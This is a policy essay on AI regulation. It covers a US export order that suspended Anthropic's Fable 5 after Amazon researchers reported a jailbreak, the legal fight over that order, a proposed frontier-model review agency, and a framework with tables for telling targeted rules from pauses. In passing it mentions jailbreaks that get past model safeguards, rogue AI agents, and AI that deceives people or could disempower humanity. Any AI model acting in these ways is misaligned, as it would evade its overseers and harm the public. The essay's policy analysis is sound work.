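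Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter didn't identify any such use, and the provision is an odd basis for cutting off people from other countries, such as Canadians. The other lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This second provision fits better, but it applies only to exports.

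Whether there was an export depends on what "release" means. Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers back, while the weights, which are the technology itself, stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which also counts against the government. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, and members would have had less reason to pass it if existing law already did so.

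The government's best reply is distillation, which means copying much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. If a Chinese laboratory can do this, giving it the answers is a bit like giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review compares the answers to compiled software. Engineers can slowly work back from compiled software to the source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Chinese laboratories have already distilled American models on a large scale. But distillation takes many questions, so limiting how many each customer may ask would address it without banning every foreign user.

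Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, considers another theory. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so certain answers from a model might be controlled technology. This theory avoids the argument over "release", since the user plainly receives the answer. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

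Rozenshtein still found the government's authority plausible on its face, but Harvard Law Review thought it a considerable stretch to treat an answer as a release. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case for acting quickly, with the government stopping the export first and judging the technical merits afterwards. That is a good reason for a short emergency order if the law allows one.

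No court has decided whether it does. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and Legion said that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 act and the president's emergency economic powers, which don't extend to "informational materials". It also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political importance. Rasser says the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs.

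Legion withdrew the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case "was never just about Legion" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). She thinks every company that builds on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules. A later commerce secretary could send a similar letter, and the company receiving it would not know whether it was lawful.

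### Rasser's agency

Rasser concludes that the government had no option between doing nothing and shutting the models down. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary tests, ten days before Lutnick's letter.

He is right that the government had no agreed way to check Amazon's claim, but he overstates the lack of milder remedies. If Sacks is correct, officials had already asked for a fix. Lutnick's second letter also shows that the department could allow access to named users only. It might have done that on 12 June if it had known whom to trust and how serious the problem was.

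Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency to find that out, with CAISI as its technical core. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, and outside experts would check the results. If someone later reported a serious threat, the agency would have 72 hours to judge the claim before issuing a temporary order, and it would have to publish or file written reasons within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The government would have to prove its case, and companies could go to court.

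The remedy would depend on the finding:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair, then monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what someone could do with the model for harm | Conditions on release, fewer users and more detailed records of use |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes the safeguards |
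| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The June finding belongs in the table's top row on Anthropic's account, and in one of the bottom two on Sacks's. The episode ended roughly with a repair. The agency's testers might have settled the disagreement, though the table would not have.

Rasser's 30-day review would probably not have found the jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the American government, Britain's institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Amazon's researchers then succeeded within days. The emergency procedure would have helped more, because the order would have been narrower and Anthropic could have challenged the reasons for it. The shutdown would not necessarily have been shorter, since a temporary order issued on 15 June could have stayed in force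 until mid-July, two weeks longer than the actual shutdown lasted.

Some people oppose any compulsory review. A month before the shutdown, Lyons (2026) predicted in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, for the American Enterprise Institute, that it would add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition. Rasser answers that companies already test their models before release, so the review would mostly run alongside those tests, and that they can plan for a fixed delay but not for a sudden shutdown. His answer is fair for a company like Anthropic, but weaker for a small laboratory that does less testing and might have to wait the full 30 days.

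The agency would also need money. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped agency would cost about $84 million a year. Without enough money, the agency's reviews could become slow or a formality, and so could the Pentagon's tests if the office that runs them loses most of its funds.

Rasser's proposed agency would risk regulatory capture. He replies that the June shutdown was already capture, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to it and nobody independent had checked the report. Amazon does compete with Anthropic, but it is also a major investor in the company, so this is a weak example of a business using the government against a rival. Rasser is more convincing about secrecy. Nobody outside the government can see why officials believed Amazon, whereas his agency would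 have to publish its findings. It would also have to use several competing evaluators and get its funding from Congress, not from fees.

Companies could still capture the regulator through the technical standards. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and an agency short of staff would be tempted to adopt it. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is sensible for judging one model at a time. But if every leading company released an equally dangerous model, a jailbreak of any one of them would score low on that criterion, because attackers could use the others.

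Politicisation is the harder objection. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Rasser says his argument doesn't depend on whether the order was retaliation, since even a sound technical case needs a fair procedure. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, overlapping terms, because the commerce secretary can currently dismiss CAISI's head at will. Fixed terms may not be enough. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for certain kinds of misconduct or neglect. Companies would probably be better protected if the government had to give written reasons and a judge could see the classified evidence. Amodei's plan needs both safeguards too.

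The June shutdown is also a poor basis for predicting how often this will happen, because Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms. Officials and a company that trusted each other might have settled the matter by telephone. But the case shows that a government can stop people using a frontier model without a pause law, and that a president who campaigns against AI regulation may be willing to do it.

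Congress may set the threshold for emergency powers much higher than Rasser does. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency authority would apply only to catastrophic risks, such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. On Anthropic's account, the June finding would have fallen far short of that threshold. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders only if officials can't use another law instead. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* therefore argues that export-control orders should have to meet the same standards as the rest of AI law. Without that change, a commerce secretary who disagreed with Rasser's agency could ignore its findings and send another letter.

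## How can one tell a targeted rule from a pause?

How a rule works is a better guide to its effect on defence than what it is called. The order that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only required a licence for foreign users of the two products, yet for two weeks almost nobody could use either of them. A rule can also sound more drastic than it is. eWeek wrote of a "30-day pause" under Executive Order 14409, but any company can decline that process.

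### Eight questions to put to a rule

1. Is work allowed unless someone stops it, or stopped unless someone approves it? Under the EU's AI Act, a company can sell a general-purpose model without asking permission, and the European Commission has to act if it wants the model withdrawn. Medicines work the other way, since a drug company can't sell a new one until a regulator approves it. If the regulator is slow, a bad AI model stays on sale, whereas a good medicine stays off the market.
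2. Does the rule stop training, internal use, release or one particular use? Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to build later ones, but the company could sell that model to the Pentagon on the day it was ready. A halt to training would leave today's models on sale and prevent new ones.
3. Which developers and systems does it cover? Hegseth excluded only Anthropic, so the Pentagon could move its work to other companies' models. If a rule stopped every frontier developer, there would be no other supplier to turn to.
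4. What ends it, and could anyone meet that condition today? OpenAI's September halt ended after 11 days because it depended on repairs that the company's own engineers could make. In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely, a call that Sanders quotes in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). No company could bring about a consensus by itself.
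5. Who decides, by what deadline, and does silence mean yes? American companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials do nothing in that time, the merger can go ahead.
6. Can the company appeal, and would a ruling come in time to matter? Hegseth excluded Anthropic on 3 March and the appeals court ruled on 25 September. That is nearly seven months, about as long as the average American lead over China.
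7. Do defence users keep access in the meantime? Executive Order 14409 lets the National Security Agency examine a model before most people have it. In June Anthropic suspended its two models for all users and announced no exception for the armed forces.
8. Does the rule depend on rivals doing the same? The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years later some of them still haven't. A rule with such a condition can't cost a country its lead, but it may never start.

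One of the answers can outweigh the rest, so they can't be added up into a score. A rule with a narrow scope, a right of appeal and a waiver for the armed forces may still be a pause for the companies it covers if none of them can meet its conditions.

### Why the label settles nothing

An approval rule becomes a pause in practice once developers can't tell when approval will come, even if no official intends it. China requires a government licence for each new video game. In March 2018 it stopped issuing them while it reorganised the departments responsible, and it did not start again until December, although no minister had announced a ban on new games.

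An AI law that required approval before release, without a deadline, could become a pause even if legislators called it testing. The agency might be short of staff, like the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division with three of its ten posts filled, or the testers might not have agreed on what counts as passing. A deadline helps only if the agency can't keep restarting it by asking for more documents. The law also has to state what happens when the agency misses the deadline. If the agency is overworked, automatic approval will let some models through unexamined, while automatic refusal will hold up good ones. For defence the better default is probably approval, with the power to extend the review once if testers have already found a specific danger.

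A short halt with a clear end can work like a test. Testing a model before release usually means holding it back while others examine it, so a person who objects to every halt also objects to most of this testing. OpenAI used its September halt to find and repair weaknesses in its closed environments. A law that required such a halt once, for 11 days, would be called a pause and would use up about 5% of a seven-month lead. It would use up more of the lead if companies had to repeat the halt for every model.

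### What a repeated wait costs

A single pause delays developers once, while a rule that applies to each new model delays them every time. How much it slows them depends on what they can do while they wait:

new cycle = T + w(1 − p)

Here T is the usual time between model generations and w is the wait. The overlap, p, is the share of the wait that a developer fills with work it would have had to do anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a company normally produces a new generation every four months and a law adds a three-month wait. If the company can do nothing useful during the wait (p = 0), each generation takes seven months and the company advances at 57% of its old pace. If it can fill two-thirds of the wait (p = 2/3), each generation takes five months and it advances at 80% of its old pace.

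| Wait | Overlap (p) | New cycle | Pace compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 5 months | 80% |
| 3 months | 0 | 7 months | 57% |
| 3 months | 2/3 | 5 months | 80% |
| 12 months | 0 | 16 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 2/3 | 8 months | 50% |

A one-month wait that leaves a company idle sets it back as much as a three-month wait that it mostly fills with other work. The 12-month rows show how an approval requirement with no deadline might affect a company if the agency took a year to review each model.

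After two generations with a three-month wait for each and no overlap, the company is six months behind where it would have been, and it falls further behind with each later model. Six months is the delay the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for. If every American developer were in this position and China did not slow, a seven-month lead would last about 16 months. With two-thirds overlap, it would last nearly three years. A rule that its supporters call targeted can therefore reduce the lead by more than the six-month pause they reject.

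A wait that covers only one use of a model slows the developer less, because more work can overlap with the wait. Under Amodei's proposal, the overlap is the work that staff do with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, p is 2/3 and a 90-day wait produces the five-month cycle. The overlap shrinks as models improve. If the new model would make research three times as fast, p is 1/3 and the cycle is six months.

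A three-month wait before public release might barely slow development, since the company could start on its next model immediately. Customers would get every model three months late, but the delay would not grow with each generation. Armed forces with a waiver would not have to wait.

Overlap also varies between companies. A large laboratory with several teams can usually give its staff other work, but a newcomer with a single model may have little else to work on. The same three months could slow OpenAI slightly and be close to a pause for a smaller rival.

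### What the pause and ban bills would do

Sanders has sponsored two bills that would stop some AI work outright. His pause and his ban on superintelligence, often discussed as separate proposals, are both in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Casar introduced in September. The Senate version is S. 5493 and the House version is H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Both are in committee and will expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them and could change the wording.

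Under the House version, the pause would cover AI systems whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The EU imposes extra duties on developers that pass the same threshold, while this bill would require them to stop. The pause would cover more than the newest models, since by most estimates GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, used about twice as many operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

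The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The Standard reports that until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train for a particular job) a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one.

No company can meet that condition today, because it depends on a department that doesn't exist. New agencies can take a long time to become fully operational. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Republican senators refused to confirm a director, and the bureau could not use some of its powers until President Obama installed one without their approval in January 2012. If "fully staffed" meant every post had to be filled, the pause might never end. The president would also have a good deal of control over its length, and could leave posts empty to prolong it or hire quickly and approve minimal rules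 to end it.

When the temporary halt ended, a permanent system of regulation would begin. To build advanced AI, a company would need a federal charter and would have to let regulators inspect all its systems and buildings and talk to any of its staff, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Every advanced model would need approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, sets no deadline for the approvals and describes no appeal.

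The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. In the summary, Sanders and Casar apply it to AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a narrower test, under which an AI must exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. Casar told reporters that the bill would also prohibit "AI building AI", models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, and models that deceive people. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction.

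The sponsors do not mention the armed forces in their summary. They say that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the government, but "entity" is a broader word. Whether the ban covers the armed forces would matter little in practice, because the Pentagon gets its frontier models from companies, which the ban plainly covers.

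The Pentagon could presumably keep its existing models during the pause. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. But if the ban on modifying and fine-tuning also covered released models, a company could not adapt one for a classified network or retrain it after someone found a way past its safeguards. The department would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "unauthorized cyberattacks". The word "unauthorized" may help the military, because it might leave room for attacks that a government has authorised.

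Sanders introduced his other bill, S. 4214, in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. It covers sites that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computers. The energy secretary could enforce it through inspections and subpoenas.

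The U.S. Senate bill would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passes new laws. These laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and make sure AI companies share their wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and win the consent of local communities. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

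A later Congress could ignore this list, because one Congress can't bind the next, and lift the moratorium with a single sentence. But it would have to pass a law to do so. If Congress were deadlocked, the moratorium would continue indefinitely, whereas one with an end date would expire without a vote.

S. 4214 contains no defence clause, waiver or appeal, so the Pentagon would also have to stop building any large data centre for its own AI. The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any ally has laws like those Sanders describes, so the ban would probably stop sales to British and Japanese data centres as well as Chinese ones. That would slow America's allies along with some of its rivals.

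The table compares the pause, the ban and the moratorium with four narrower rules. For the two parts of the Sanders–Casar bill, "none mentioned" means that the sponsors' summary mentions none.

| Question | Sanders–Casar pause | Superintelligence ban | Data-centre moratorium | Executive Order 14409 | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's checkpoints | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
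| Default | Stopped | Banned | Stopped | Allowed | One use stopped | Allowed until a limit | Stopped without a licence |
| What stops | Training, changes, new releases | Development and use | Building and upgrading | Nothing | Using a model to build later ones | Training or use | Use by foreigners |
| Who is covered | Systems above 10^25 operations | Everyone | Large AI sites | Volunteers with strong hacking models | Significantly better models | Models past the limit | Two Anthropic models |
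| What ends it | Staffed department with rules | Nothing | A new law | 30 days at most | 60 to 90 days | Better safeguards | A licence or new letter |
| Who decides, and when | Department, no date | No decision to make | Congress, no date | NSA, within 30 days | The clock, unless an agency extends it | Government, date not set | Commerce secretary, no date |
| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned | None | Not needed | Not set | Administrative process | Courts only |
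| Defence access | Existing models | None to banned systems | Existing sites | Yes, and early | Yes | Existing models | Legal for Americans, but cut off |
| Needs rivals to join | No, but seeks treaties | No, but seeks treaties | No, but restricts chip exports | No | No | No | No |

The pause and the moratorium both count as pauses on any reading, though the moratorium covers only building work. The executive order is a rather weak form of targeted regulation. The June order was a de facto pause for the users of two models and had almost no effect on anyone else.

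### Where reasonable readers would differ

Amodei's checkpoints are the hardest to classify. They look targeted because work may continue until a model passes a limit. But suppose the law then required a developer to prove that it could catch every rogue agent. If no company could do that today, every developer that reached the limit would have to stop. Some readers will see this as a targeted rule working as intended, because any company can restart by solving the problem. Others will call it a pause, however good the reason for it, because nobody knows how to meet the condition. Legislators could narrow the disagreement by naming, in advance, evidence that a careful company could produce with current methods. If they can't name any, they should call the rule a pause and defend it as one.

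AI companies have made promises of this kind themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. The release is only partly right to present the bill as holding the companies to their word, because their promises depended on a finding that a particular system was too dangerous, whereas the bill would stop every covered system without one.

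Readers may also disagree about whether the waiting period is a pause because they compare it with different things. If AI became so good at research that a new generation took one month instead of four, a three-month wait with no overlap would stretch the cycle back to four months. An investor might call that a pause, because the companies would be moving at a quarter of the pace they could have reached. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement would say that nothing had slowed down, because a generation took four months before AI sped up the research. For defence, the useful comparison is with China. If Chinese laboratories were still taking four months, the wait would not shrink the lead over them, but if they had automated their research too, it would shrink the lead a great deal. Amodei's plan would also let an agency extend the wait, and without a limit on extensions the "speed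 limit" could become a permanent bar on using the model for research.

The dispute over the superintelligence ban is about whether it covers models that already exist. OpenAI greeted GPT-6 Astra in September with "Welcome to the AGI era", where AGI means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. A prosecutor could use the words "match or exceed" to argue that models now on sale are illegal, an argument that would be much harder to make under the press release's wording. Casar's reassurance about ChatGPT suggests that the sponsors don't intend this. But a company whose executives could go to prison for recklessness would not rely on a remark to reporters, and it might hold back a model well below the ban's threshold. If the broad definition did cover today's models, the armed forces would lose tools they use every day, with no date or condition for getting them back, which would be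 worse for defence than the pause.

The moratorium on data centres doesn't stop any training run, so one could fairly call it a labour and environmental measure, but Sanders presents it as part of a response to calls for "reasonable pauses to the development of artificial intelligence". Little would change in the first few months, because existing sites would keep running. Over several years, American developers would have to divide a fixed supply of computing power between training and customers while China kept building. On the earlier assumption that each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to a country's lead, the American lead would eventually shrink by about that much each time China doubled its own computing power. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it might also stop companies from installing the hardware that the Institute for Progress wants for checking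 compliance with an international agreement, including an agreement to pause.

A rule can also be light for one company and a ban for another. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, Scripps News reports. This is a modest demand for OpenAI, which runs its models on servers it controls. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't switch off the copies on other people's computers, so the bill, read literally, would stop it from publishing its most powerful models. That would hurt some defence users, because a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to worry about a supplier withdrawing it. Others would gain if the bill kept the strongest models from hostile states.

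The FRONTIER Act is easier to classify as a targeted rule. It would require independent audits in addition to its emergency powers, Scripps News reports, but work could continue unless officials intervened. Such bills may have better prospects than Sanders's. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

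People who call themselves opponents of a pause differ over whether they would support one that rivals joined. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi reads this as an objection to a pause without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody. He suspects Amodei would still refuse, because Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

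Other statements by AI executives are more encouraging for a joint pause. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* reports that Hassabis said in January he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. An executive with that view can oppose the Sanders–Casar bill without contradicting himself, because its pause would start immediately in the United States, before any of the international agreements it calls for existed. He might prefer a law that applied only once China had a matching one, although such a law, like the test-ban treaty, could wait decades to take effect.
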